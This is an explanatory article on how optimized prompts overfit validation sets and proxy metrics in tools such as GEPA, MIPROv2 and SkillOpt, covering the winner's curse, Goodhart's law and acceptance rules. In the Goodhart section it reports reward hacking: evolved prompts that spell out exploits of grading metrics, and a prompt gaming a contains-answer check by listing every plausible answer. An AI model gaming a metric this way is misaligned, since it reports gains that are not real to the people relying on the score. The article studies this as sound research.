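# Overfitting of optimized prompts to development sets and proxy metrics

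## What does an automated prompt search do, and what can its score get wrong?

A prompt is the text that a language model receives along with each input. It contains instructions, often rules about the form of the answer, and sometimes a few worked examples. How well the model does the task depends a good deal on the prompt's wording, which people long refined by trial and error. A prompt optimizer, a program usually driven by a language model, automates this work by proposing new versions of a prompt, scoring them on a set of examples and keeping the one that scores best. An optimized prompt overfits when part of its advantage exists only on the examples, or only under the scoring rule, used to select it.

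The gains can be large. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) optimized a system that answers questions by searching a document collection twice. The prompt for the second search was originally one line, which told the model to write a query based on the question and a summary of the first search's results. Their optimizer, GEPA, replaced it with about a page of advice. The new prompt told the model to look for documents that the first search missed, to avoid rephrasing the question, and to search for the wider region if the question concerned that region but the summary covered only a small parish. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of such questions, the system's score with GPT-4.1 Mini rose from 38 to 69 on questions that were not used in the prompt search. The score computed during a prompt search is usually higher than the score on unseen questions.

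### The metric and the three data sets

A metric turns an output into a score, usually between 0 and 1. It can be a rule, such as exact match, which gives credit only if the normalized output equals the reference answer. It can also be a second language model that grades answers, known as an LLM judge. Agrawal and colleagues define the aim of the search as finding the prompt π that maximizes

E over (x, m) ~ T of μ(Φ(x; π), m)

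where x is an input, m is whatever the metric needs for grading (a reference answer, say, or a set of unit tests), Φ is the system running with that prompt, μ is the metric, and T is the distribution from which the tasks come. Their full version also allows changes to the model's weights, which GEPA leaves alone.

No search can compute this average, because it has a limited number of runs and examples. Practitioners divide the examples into three sets. The optimizer uses failures on the training set to rewrite the prompt. Scores on the validation set, also called the development set or selection set, determine which version to keep. The held-out test set is kept out of both steps and used only to measure the result. Improvement is measured against the seed prompt, which is the prompt the search starts from.

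### One round of GEPA

GEPA starts with only the seed prompt in its pool and scores it on every validation example before the first round. Each later version that passes a first check joins the pool as a candidate, with its own score on each validation example.

GEPA starts each round by choosing a parent, the candidate prompt it will rewrite. For every validation example, it records which candidates have the top score. It drops any candidate if another does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. It then draws a parent at random from the rest, with probability proportional to the number of examples on which each has the top score. For example, suppose there are four validation examples and three candidates. A solves the first, second and third, B solves the third and fourth, and C solves the second and third. C is dropped because A solves both of those and the first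 as well. A has the top score on three examples and B on two, so A becomes the parent with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. B has a lower average than A but is kept because only B solves the fourth example. This method seems to help. On four benchmarks with the model Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues gained 12.4 points over the seed prompt with it, compared with 6.1 when they always rewrote the candidate with the best average.

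GEPA then runs the system with the parent prompt on a minibatch, a few random training examples (three by default). It records the inputs, reasoning, outputs, scores and any comments from the metric, such as a compiler error or a failed line of a rubric. A language model receives this record with the parent prompt and writes a new prompt. In DSPy, an open-source library that includes GEPA, the model receives the metric's comments verbatim, and the record omits examples with a perfect score by default, according to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*.

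GEPA then runs the new prompt on the same minibatch and discards it if its average score does not rise. This test is easy to pass because the model wrote the prompt using feedback on what went wrong in those same examples. With three examples and a right-or-wrong metric, one more correct answer is also enough. If the prompt passes, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool. GEPA repeats these rounds until the budget runs out, then returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

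Agrawal and colleagues keep the content of the validation examples away from the optimizer, but the search still uses the validation scores to choose both the parents and the winner. Validation also takes up most of the budget. Their runs with Qwen3 8B used between about 1,800 and 7,100 task attempts each, while 79 to 737 attempts on training examples were enough to reach the best prompts. According to the reference page for GEPA's *optimize* function, if a user supplies no validation set, the function uses the training set instead, so the optimizer learns from the same examples used to score its prompts. When Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to write fast code for particular graphics-processor tasks, they deliberately passed the same tasks as both sets, because the code for those tasks was itself the product.

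The seed is in the pool from the start, so the returned prompt can't score below it on the validation set, but it can on other examples. In the same paper, a variant of GEPA that merges candidates returned a prompt for Qwen3 8B that scored 28.2 on the test set of IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 36.9 for the seed.

### MIPROv2 and SkillOpt

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an optimizer whose successor, MIPROv2, searches over both instructions and worked examples. MIPROv2 first prepares a fixed stock of both, then uses Bayesian optimization, which chooses the next combination to try based on the results of past trials. Each trial normally scores one combination on a minibatch of the validation set, and DSPy's implementation returns the combination that did best on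 the full set.

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) optimizes a skill document, a short text of procedures that an agent receives before each task. An optimizer model proposes additions, deletions and replacements, with a default budget that starts at four edits per step. The edited document replaces the current one only if it scores strictly higher on the selection set. The optimizer model also consults a record of rejected edits so that it can avoid repeating them.

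These programs differ, but they all choose among candidates by a validation score. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* that GEPA and SkillOpt both rely on such a score being informative about examples not used in the search.

### Where the points go

Suppose a company optimizes a prompt for answering customers' questions about their bills. It has an archive of old questions and uses an LLM judge as the metric. The numbers below are invented, and each is a gain over the seed prompt in percentage points of acceptable answers.

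| Gain over the seed | Questions | Grader | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation gain | validation set from the archive | LLM judge | 20 |
| Expected gain on the same metric | fresh questions from the archive | LLM judge | 8 |
| True quality gain on the archive | fresh questions from the archive | human experts | 5 |
| True gain in use | questions customers send after launch | human experts | 3 |

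The search reported 20 points and the company got 3. The missing 17 are the sum of the steps down the table:

(20 − 8) + (8 − 5) + (5 − 3) = 12 + 3 + 2 = 17

The 12 points are the part of the gain that was tied to the particular validation examples, and some of that part is luck. Each validation score is the prompt's real average plus an error that depends on which questions were in the set, and the highest of many scores tends to include an error in the prompt's favor. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse, and it grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of examples. If the training and validation sets overlap, memorization can add to the bias, since a prompt may then contain the answers to the questions used to score it. In one run by Giummarra and colleagues, SkillOpt raised a word-overlap score on the selection set from 0.62 to 0.78 while the score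 on held-out questions fell by 3 points.

This first loss, the overstatement, is the gain on the validation set minus the gain on held-out data. Inflation is a single prompt's validation score minus its held-out score on the same metric, so the overstatement equals the winner's inflation minus the seed's. A seed written before anyone drew the validation set has no inflation on average, but in any single run its validation score may be too high or too low by chance.

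The next 3 points disappear because the LLM judge and the experts disagree about what counts as better. The judge is a proxy metric, a stand-in that only partly agrees with the quality people want. A prompt can raise the proxy score without improving that quality. For instance, GEPA's default evaluator checks whether the output contains the reference answer, so a prompt that told the model to list every plausible answer would score well. The last 2 points disappear because of distribution shift, a difference between the archive and what customers ask now.

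The sum is an identity and holds for any numbers on a common scale, but individual terms can be negative. Exact match may mark a correct answer wrong because of its phrasing, and then a better prompt can improve true quality by more than the score shows. Terms of opposite sign can also cancel, so a validation gain that matches the gain in use does not prove that the metric was sound. The split between the second and third terms depends on the order of the steps. If the judge errs more on new questions than on archived ones, a company that moved to live questions before bringing in the experts would divide the same 5 points differently.

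Fresh examples scored by the same metric reveal only the first term. The company could buy ten thousand more archived questions, run the judge on all of them, and get a very precise estimate of 8, but the estimate would not move towards 5 or 3. Wahi (2026) makes the same distinction between new inputs and new evaluators in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, noting that new inputs can expose a prompt fitted to particular cases but not a shortcut that works on the judge everywhere. Yang and colleagues report SkillOpt's scores on a separate test split and conclude that the numbers measure generalization rather than fit to the validation set. That is right about the first term, but the test split comes from the same benchmark and is graded by the same kind of scorer, so the scores don't reveal the other two.

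### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a past statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Prompt search is convenient for studying this because the measure, the pressure and the outcome can all be logged as numbers.

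Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The regressional kind requires only noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus a random error, selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. This mechanism accounts for most of the first term of the sum, where the goal is the prompt's expected metric score, the proxy is its average on the validation set, and the error is sampling luck. If true scores and errors both follow normal distributions with equal variance, half of any candidate's lead over the average candidate is, in expectation, luck. Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest to beat, by applying Bayes' rule. Both are right, because one can shrink the estimate to a sensible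 size, but the winner will still be worse than its raw score. Under this model, the winner will also be better, on average, than a candidate picked at random, though it may well be worse than the seed if most rewrites do harm. Random grading errors by the metric cause the same effect in the second term.

The extremal kind appears when selection reaches a region where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. An LLM judge may agree with experts on ordinary answers without ever having been given the kind of answer an optimized prompt produces. The causal kind appears when someone acts on a feature that accompanied quality without causing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a learned metric may learn to reward length, and optimization then produces longer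 answers that are no better. Both kinds belong mainly to the second term.

The adversarial kind involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. A language model that is told to raise a score and shown the grader's comments is in roughly the same position as the bounty hunters, though it doesn't need goals of its own to find the loophole. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) found that when GEPA evolved prompts against exploitable metrics, the prompts often stated the exploit in plain words.

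The third term fits Goodhart's law least well. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" only when optimization itself causes the relationship to collapse. This happens when the search tunes the prompt to patterns specific to the archive, and the archive score stops predicting performance in use, which it used to predict fairly well. If the score stops predicting performance only because customers start asking about something else, that is not a Goodhart effect, because the search didn't cause the change.

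El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, with long tails (rare but very large errors) favouring the strong form.

### Which metric errors do harm

Wahi gives a formula for the second term, metric gain minus true gain. R is the true reward of an output, which Biddulph and Carroll describe as the reward one "would be happy to optimize", and R̂ is the proxy reward that the metric assigns. J and Ĵ are their averages over inputs and outputs under a given prompt. The gap g = Ĵ − J is the amount by which the metric overrates that prompt. The second term equals g(new prompt) − g(seed).

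If the metric overrates every output by the same constant, so that R̂ = R + c, then g equals c for both prompts and the difference is zero. A judge that scores every answer ten points too high still measures the gain correctly and ranks every candidate correctly. The error does harm only if it differs between outputs and the search can shift the system towards the overrated ones.

A small calculation by Wahi shows how much the second condition matters. In it, a system can produce five outputs. The table gives each output's frequency under the seed prompt, its true reward, and its scores from two faulty metrics.

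| Output | Frequency under the seed | True reward | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Each metric's largest error is 0.9, which metric A makes on the rare output e and metric B makes on the common output a. Wahi models prompt search as a single dial that shifts probability, within limits, towards one end of the list of outputs or the other. The dial is only an illustration, and real prompts need not behave like it. Under metric A, the highest-scoring setting raises the average score from 0.30 to 0.79 and the true reward from 0.31 to 0.60. The score overstates the improvement, but the true reward still rises because turning the dial towards e first shifts probability to the good output c, and e makes up only about 11% of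 outputs at the dial's limit. Under metric B, the score rises only from 0.75 to 0.87 while the true reward falls from 0.31 to 0.04, because the dial only has to make the seed prompt's most common output even more common. Metric A can also lower the true reward if the search can shift the outputs further. When Wahi replaces the dial with a procedure that draws many outputs and returns the one that metric A scores highest, the true reward first climbs to 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10 as the procedure returns e more often.

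A search that stays close to the seed can still widen the gap between the metric's score and true quality, though its distance from the seed limits how much the gap can change. In another of Wahi's examples, three equally likely outputs are all worthless, but the metric wrongly gives the second one full marks. A small shift of probability towards that output raises the gap from 0.33 to 0.40, while a much larger shift away from it lowers the gap to 0.15. If the metric's errors span a range of width W, the gap can change by at most W√(d/2), where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of outputs has moved from the old one. For the small shift, this limit is 0.08 and the actual change is 0.07.

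However, the ceiling applies to changes in the model's outputs, while prompt optimizers usually limit changes to the prompt's text. SkillOpt's edit budget is one such text limit, but a single new line in a prompt can change most of what a model writes.

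## How much of a validation gain comes from choosing the luckiest prompt?

In the billing example, 12 of the 20 points disappeared when the company tested the prompt on fresh questions from the same archive. Anyone running a prompt search can estimate how much of such a loss comes from luck before collecting a test set. The estimate depends on the number of validation examples, the number of candidates, and how often a candidate's outcome on an example differs from the seed prompt's.

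### The noise in one comparison

Suppose a new prompt and the seed prompt both run on the same n validation examples, and the metric marks each output right or wrong. Each example counts as +1 if the new prompt fixes a wrong answer, −1 if it breaks a right one, and 0 otherwise. The measured gain is the average of these scores. Examples that both prompts get right, or both get wrong, don't help show which prompt is better.

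Let q be the share of examples on which the outcome changes and Δ the true gain. The square of each number is 1 when the outcome changes and 0 otherwise, so the average square is q and the variance of one number is q − Δ². Averaging over n independent examples gives

variance of the measured gain = (q − Δ²)/n

Suppose a prompt rewrite changes the outcome on 20% of examples and, on average, fixes as many as it breaks, so that q = 0.2 and Δ = 0. On 50 examples, about ten outcomes change, and the standard error of the measured gain is √(0.2/50), or 6.3 percentage points. If the rewrite happens to fix three more examples than it breaks, the measured gain is 6 points. The standard error is 11.2 points with 16 examples and 2.8 with 256.

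Prompts that behave almost alike are easier to compare. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) found per-example variances between about 0.03 and 0.2 when language models rewrote their own instructions. At a variance of 0.03, the standard error on 50 examples is only 2.4 points.

### The best of K candidates

The error in a measured gain is the candidate's luck on the validation set minus the seed's luck. The seed's luck is the same in every comparison, so if the seed happened to do badly on these examples, all K gains are inflated by the same amount. This shared error doesn't affect which candidate wins, and it averages out to zero over many validation sets, so the winner's curse comes from the candidates' own errors.

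If no candidate is truly better or worse than the seed, and the errors are roughly normal, the winner's expected false gain is

κ × √(v/n)

where v is the part of the variance per example that candidates don't share, and κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. κ is 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. Hu and Tang estimated v from how much pairs of candidates differ from each other, and it came to between 44% and 60% of the total variance in most of their settings. Half is therefore a reasonable guess. With 16 candidates, q = 0.2 and half the variance shared, v is 0.1:

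| Validation examples | Standard error of one gain | Expected false gain of the best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11.2 points | 14.0 points |
| 50 | 6.3 points | 7.9 points |
| 256 | 2.8 points | 3.5 points |

If the candidates shared none of the noise, the expected false gains would be 20, 11 and 5 points. The size of the validation set matters more than the number of candidates. Quadrupling the candidates from 4 to 16 raises the false gain by about 70%, while quadrupling the validation examples halves it.

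A common shortcut replaces κ with √(2 ln K). This is the leading term of an approximation for very large K, and it is too high because the next term is negative and shrinks slowly. The shortcut gives 1.67 instead of 1.03 for 4 candidates and 2.35 instead of 1.77 for 16. Even for 1,000 candidates it is about 15% too high. For a GEPA run that scored nine candidates on 100 HotpotQA questions, Giummarra and colleagues report 3.8 points of selection noise using the shortcut, but a median false gain of 2.6 points in a simulation without any real improvement.

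Using the wrong standard error can cause a larger error than the shortcut does. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) audited their own AutoML engine, a program that tries many machine-learning models on a dataset and returns the best one. The engine had picked its winners by their scores on the test set. They multiplied the standard error of a single model's accuracy by √(2 ln K) to get an upper bound of 1.30 points on the resulting bias. They then reran the search and recorded which model they would have picked using a separate validation set. The realized bias was 0.27 points, about a fifth of the bound.

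Most of that difference probably comes from the shared test rows. An unusually easy set of rows raises every model's score without favoring any, but the standard error of a single score includes this luck. With the roughly 40 candidates they assumed, the shortcut explains only a factor of about 1.3. Zhang and Zhao point out that part of the difference is also due to definitions. The bound compares the winner with an average candidate, while the measurement compares it with a model that validation had already chosen well.

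### When candidates really differ

Real candidates differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is genuine. If their true effects have standard deviation s and their own errors have standard deviation e, the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is s²/(s² + e²). Suppose 16 rewrites lower the score by 7 points on average, and their true effects have a standard deviation of 7. On 16 examples, e is 7.9 points, so the winner leads the average rewrite by 18.7 points, and 44% of that lead, or 8.2 points, is real. The winner's true gain over the seed is therefore 1.2 points, although its measured gain is 11.7.

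A search that proposes one rewrite at a time also has a winner's curse, because it keeps a rewrite only if the score went up. A rewrite that is truly one standard error worse than the current prompt is kept about 16% of the time. When it is kept, its measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. On 16 examples with q = 0.2, such a rewrite would be 11 points worse than the current prompt but would look 6 points better on average when kept.

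The winner's curse also affects people who check an optimizer's choices afterwards. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) covers 12 optimization runs that each left an archive of 5 to 17 candidate prompts. On 1,000 test examples, the best candidate in the archive seemed to beat the prompt that the optimizer returned by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. But that candidate was picked for having the highest of several noisy scores on those same examples. When the best candidate was chosen on one half of the test examples and measured on the other half, its advantage became −0.001.

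### Rewriting loops with 600 held-out examples

Hu and Tang tested the theory on loops in which Qwen models improved their own instructions. In each round, the model read the current prompt and four examples that prompt had failed on, then wrote four new versions. The loop used greedy acceptance, meaning the best-scoring version replaced the current prompt if its validation score was higher. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types by the answer they ask for), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (grade-school math problems). Each loop started from a one-sentence prompt such as "Classify the question." For each task, Hu and Tang set aside 600 examples that the loop never used.

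In some runs, every candidate was scored on the 600 held-out examples. The first rewrite of a bare seed prompt often helped, and on TREC 75 to 100% of first-round candidates beat the seed. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current prompt, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Stronger models' rewrites were not much better in this respect. Selecting on noisy scores is risky here because most of the candidates that could score well by luck are bad. With 16 validation examples, only 1 to 51% of the winner's measured lead over the other rewrites in its round was real.

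They also predicted how much the loops would overstate the first rewrite they accepted, using a separate pilot to estimate how good rewrites tend to be. For rewrites accepted in the first round, the average overstatement was 9.1 points with 16 examples, compared with a predicted 9.0, and 3.2 points with 64 examples, compared with a predicted 3.8. The predictions were close only on average. With 16 examples, the overstatement on Banking77 was 12.9 points, compared with a predicted 7.0, and for the smaller model on TREC it was 1.9, compared with a predicted 5.9.

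Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses before the first run of the main experiment. They used new held-out examples and eight runs per condition. The model drew its failure examples from a separate pool so that the validation set affected only the scoring. The table shows results for the final prompts under greedy acceptance, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Held-out gain with 16 / 64 / 256 examples | Inflation with 16 / 64 / 256 examples |
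|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 |

The prediction that inflation would shrink with more examples was the best supported. Inflation fell from between 13 and 20 points with 16 examples to between 1 and 5 with 256, although the fall on Banking77 narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). Larger validation sets produced better prompts on TREC, as predicted, but not on GSM8K. Hu and Tang also expected loops with 16 examples to make the model worse on Banking77, as they had in an exploratory study, but the average loss was only 0.6 points, well within the noise, and half of the runs had no loss. The validation scores in those runs still rose by 12.5 points.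 The other two hypotheses, about stricter acceptance, also failed.

### How a lucky prompt blocks its successors

Twenty rounds of selection should have done more damage than they did if each round brought new luck. Hu and Tang prove that when every round uses a fresh validation set and all rewrites are equally harmful, the true score keeps drifting down while every accepted change shows a validation gain. Most optimizers reuse one validation set, which changes the outcome.

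Suppose the current prompt's true accuracy is 60%, but it scores 74% on the validation set by luck. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% and ordinary luck scores about 65%, so the search rejects it even though it is a real improvement of 5 points. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. The search also rejects most harmful rewrites for the same reason. A rewrite can still replace the lucky prompt if it is much better, or if it gets the same examples right by the same luck, which is quite possible since it is a revision of that prompt.

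Their data fit this account. With 16 examples, changes accepted against an already selected prompt were overstated by 5.2 points on average, while the model predicts 9.7 points for a fresh validation set. Inflation still grew, from 7.6 points above the seed's in the first three rounds to 13.6 points above it in rounds 11 to 20.

It is less clear whether lock-in prevents much real improvement. In runs with 256 examples, the share of candidates that beat the current prompt on the validation set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20, while the share that beat it on held-out examples fell only to 16%. But nearly all of those late held-out improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about the standard error of the held-out measurement, so many of them may not be real.

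Lock-in may even be useful when most rewrites do harm. In a small comparison on TREC with 64 examples, Hu and Tang compared loops that drew a new validation set every round with loops that kept the same set. Over three runs, the loops with new sets accepted 33 changes rather than 16, and a larger share of those changes were harmful. They gained 14.4 points, while the loops that kept the same set gained 21.3. This is weak evidence, because the loops with new sets also had fewer usable rewrites to choose from.

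### GEPA, MIPROv2 and stronger starting prompts

A one-sentence seed leaves a lot of room for improvement, and a large real gain can make a large false one hard to notice. Hu and Tang therefore also started loops from a competent instruction, using a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. With 16 validation examples, validation accuracy rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 examples, validation accuracy rose by 6.0 and 3.6 points and held-out accuracy by 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing the results of the first half, but both halves showed the same pattern.

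They then ran GEPA with the same task model, using a larger model to write the prompts. The table shows the average of five runs, each with a budget of 2,250 task attempts, again in percentage points.

| Task | Validation examples | Candidates in the pool | Gain on the validation set | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 91 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| TREC | 64 | 32 | 26.6 | 20.4 |
| TREC | 256 | 9 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
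| Banking77 | 16 | 91 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| Banking77 | 64 | 32 | 11.2 | 1.3 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

With 16 examples, the overstatement was 26.5 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, while the formula predicted 14.1 and 12.6. The predictions are probably too low because GEPA also uses validation scores to choose which prompts to rewrite, so the pool fills up with descendants of lucky prompts.

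Yet the prompts chosen with the small validation set were no worse. Scoring each candidate on only 16 examples let the search try about ten times as many candidates within the same budget. The extra search seems to have made up for poorer choices among the candidates. In runs with 1,000 attempts on TREC, the best candidate that Hu and Tang scored on held-out examples beat the returned prompt by 4.9 points with 16 validation examples and by 0.2 with 256. The 4.9-point gap is itself partly a winner's curse, because it uses the highest of about a dozen held-out scores.

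MIPROv2 gave a different result because its search didn't grow when validation took less compute. It chose among 16 proposed instructions in 24 trials whatever the size of the validation set. On TREC, the prompts it chose with 256 examples gained 11.4 points on held-out data, while those it chose with 16 examples gained 5.8. On Banking77 with 16 examples, the reported gain was 5 points, but the chosen prompts were 1.6 points worse than the seed prompt.

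### Overtuning in hyperparameter search

Machine-learning researchers met this problem long before prompt search, when tuning hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm fixed before training. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, separate two effects. The first, which corresponds to inflation, is the gap between the winner's validation and test scores. The second, overtuning, is how much worse the final winner does on test data than an earlier winner from the same search. A search can have a large gap without overtuning if the validation scores are all too high but still rank the configurations correctly.

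They reanalyzed seven public collections of tuning runs and expressed overtuning as a share of the largest real improvement each run reached. Among runs that noticeably improved on their starting point at some stage, about 60% had no overtuning. About 10% ended up worse than they began. The collections varied widely, from almost none to more than half of all runs.

Larger datasets reduced overtuning, as did repeated cross-validation, which averages each score over many splits of the data. Longer searches increased it, though the effect levelled off, much as inflation did in the rewriting loops. Redrawing the validation split for each configuration had mixed effects, but in searches that used a single split and a ranking metric, it widened the gap between validation and test scores and still led to better final configurations. This is good evidence that a reported score can become less accurate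 while the chosen configuration improves.

Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lévesque in which an obvious remedy, holding back a separate set to choose the final winner, made results worse because it left less data for the search.

### Stricter acceptance rules

Greedy acceptance keeps any prompt change that scores higher, whether it leads by one example or fifty. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares a loop that accepts changes this way to a researcher who runs many tests on one dataset and keeps whatever looks significant. The natural remedy is to require more evidence before accepting a change.

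A McNemar test counts only the examples whose outcome changed. If the new prompt is no better than the old one, each change is at best a fair coin flip between a fix and a break, so the new prompt passes only if coin flips would rarely produce a result as good. At the usual 5% level, five fixes and no breaks are enough (a 1 in 32 chance), but four fixes and no breaks are not (1 in 16). On 16 examples with q = 0.2, only about three outcomes change, so almost no new prompt will pass.

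PACE turns the same comparison into a betting game. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies the stake by 1.5 for every fix and by 0.5 for every break, and accepts the new prompt if the stake reaches 20. If the prompt is no better, the game is fair or unfavorable, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The user can therefore check after every example and stop early. Accepting a prompt takes at least eight fixes, and more if anything breaks. The guarantee covers one decision about one candidate, so false acceptances can still add up over a run.

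Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half of the validation set and accepts it only if it also beats the current prompt on the other half. A Bayes gate uses a prior estimate of how good rewrites tend to be. If the candidates' errors are independent, the gate accepts a rewrite only when its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s², where μ is the average effect of rewrites, s is their true spread and e is the standard error of the measured gain. For rewrites that lower the score by 7 points on average with a spread of 7, and q = 0.2, the threshold is about 18 points on 16 examples and 1 point on 256.

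ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 40 validation problems and judging each accepted change on 120 other problems. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the loop could remove for a large gain. Greedy acceptance made 3 to 3.4 changes per run, 30 to 42% of which didn't help, while PACE made only the one useful change. Both methods reached the same final accuracy with the 1.5B model. With the 3B model, PACE's accuracy was 0.20 higher, but greedy runs varied so much that the difference could be noise. When the available gain was smaller, greedy acceptance did slightly better, at 0.18 against 0.14.

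In another experiment there was no large gain to find, and random sampling made the models' answers noisier. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, nearly all useless, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE made almost no changes. ZayxShawn's tests show that a strict rule prevents pointless changes, but they provide little evidence about a search with many modest improvements to find.

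Hu and Tang first compared the rules on single decisions, using fresh validation examples for each. With 16 examples, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. A Bayes gate with a prior from pilot runs raised it by 0.28 points, and PACE raised it by 0.02. The gate did better mainly because it accepted fewer changes, 8% of the time compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. For both rules, more than half of the accepted changes were harmful. With 128 examples, the gate's advantage almost disappeared.

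The advantage didn't carry over to whole runs. These are the average held-out gains of the final prompts in the preregistered study with 16 examples, in percentage points:

| Rule | TREC, 1.5B | TREC, 7B | Banking77, 1.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| McNemar test | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Select-then-confirm | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 |
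| Bayes gate | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 |

On average, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points behind, although Hu and Tang had predicted that both would beat it. Neither difference was statistically significant. They tried a betting test like PACE, with adjustable bets, only in smaller exploratory runs. With 16 examples, it never accepted anything on the two classification tasks with the 1.5B model, so it missed the 15.8 points that greedy acceptance gained on TREC. With 64 examples, it came close to greedy acceptance for that model (16.0 against 17.8) but not for the 7B model (5.9 against 15.4). A few comparisons favored the strict rules. With 64 examples on GSM8K, for instance, the McNemar test ended at +2.7 points and greedy acceptance at −1.1.

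Lock-in is a plausible reason for the disappointing results. A current prompt with a lucky score is already hard to beat, and a strict rule makes it even harder to replace. Strict rules can also reject the first rewrite of a poor seed, which is often the most valuable rewrite in the run.

Guaranteeing with high confidence that a gain is real requires many examples. Hamm and Zhang (2026) prove in *TAME* that, with high probability, every accepted change is a real improvement if the acceptance rule requires a margin larger than the possible estimation error and uses examples the optimizer has not seen. For a single decision at 95% confidence, their error bound on N examples is √(7.4/N), which is 17 points with 256 examples and 5 points with about 3,000. The bound is cautious because it ignores how few outcomes change between similar prompts. The margin also protects only the average. In their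 prompt-editing experiment, at least one category of task got substantially worse in 13 of 30 runs while the average rose. This happened in none of 30 runs when the rule also compared each category with its starting level or its best level so far.

The best evidence for stricter acceptance comes from *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026). Its rule, TRUST, is another betting test, but it spreads one error budget over the whole run and can become less strict as it accepts more changes. It can allow a small loss, and it requires stronger evidence from validation examples that earlier rounds have already used. In tests on question answering and programming with two recent models, 2.78% of the changes that TRUST accepted made the system worse, compared with 45.59% under greedy acceptance. TRUST also had the highest average final gain of the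 rules tested, at 24.84 points.

This partly contradicts Hu and Tang, though the experiments differ. Gao and colleagues used stronger models and let the loop edit several parts of an agent instead of one instruction. TRUST's guarantee also assumes that reusing examples inflates a candidate's expected score by no more than a limit the user sets in advance. This limit is hard to set well, because inflation with 16 examples ranged from 13 to 20 points across only four settings in Hu and Tang's study. Strict rules reduce the number of bad changes, but they improve the final prompt only if the optimizer also proposes good changes large enough to pass.

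### Correcting the reported gain

A user who keeps greedy acceptance can still correct the gain the search reports. Hu and Tang compared two such corrections in 151 runs with 16 validation examples. The true gain averaged 6.2 points, and the reported gain was on average 10.8 points higher.

The method that needs no further evaluations uses only the search's own records. It estimates how much of each winner's lead over the other candidates was real and shrinks the lead accordingly. This brought the average error down to 0.7 points, but with greedy acceptance the average error within a single setting still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8. The method cannot detect luck that all the candidates share, because shared luck does not change their scores relative to one another.

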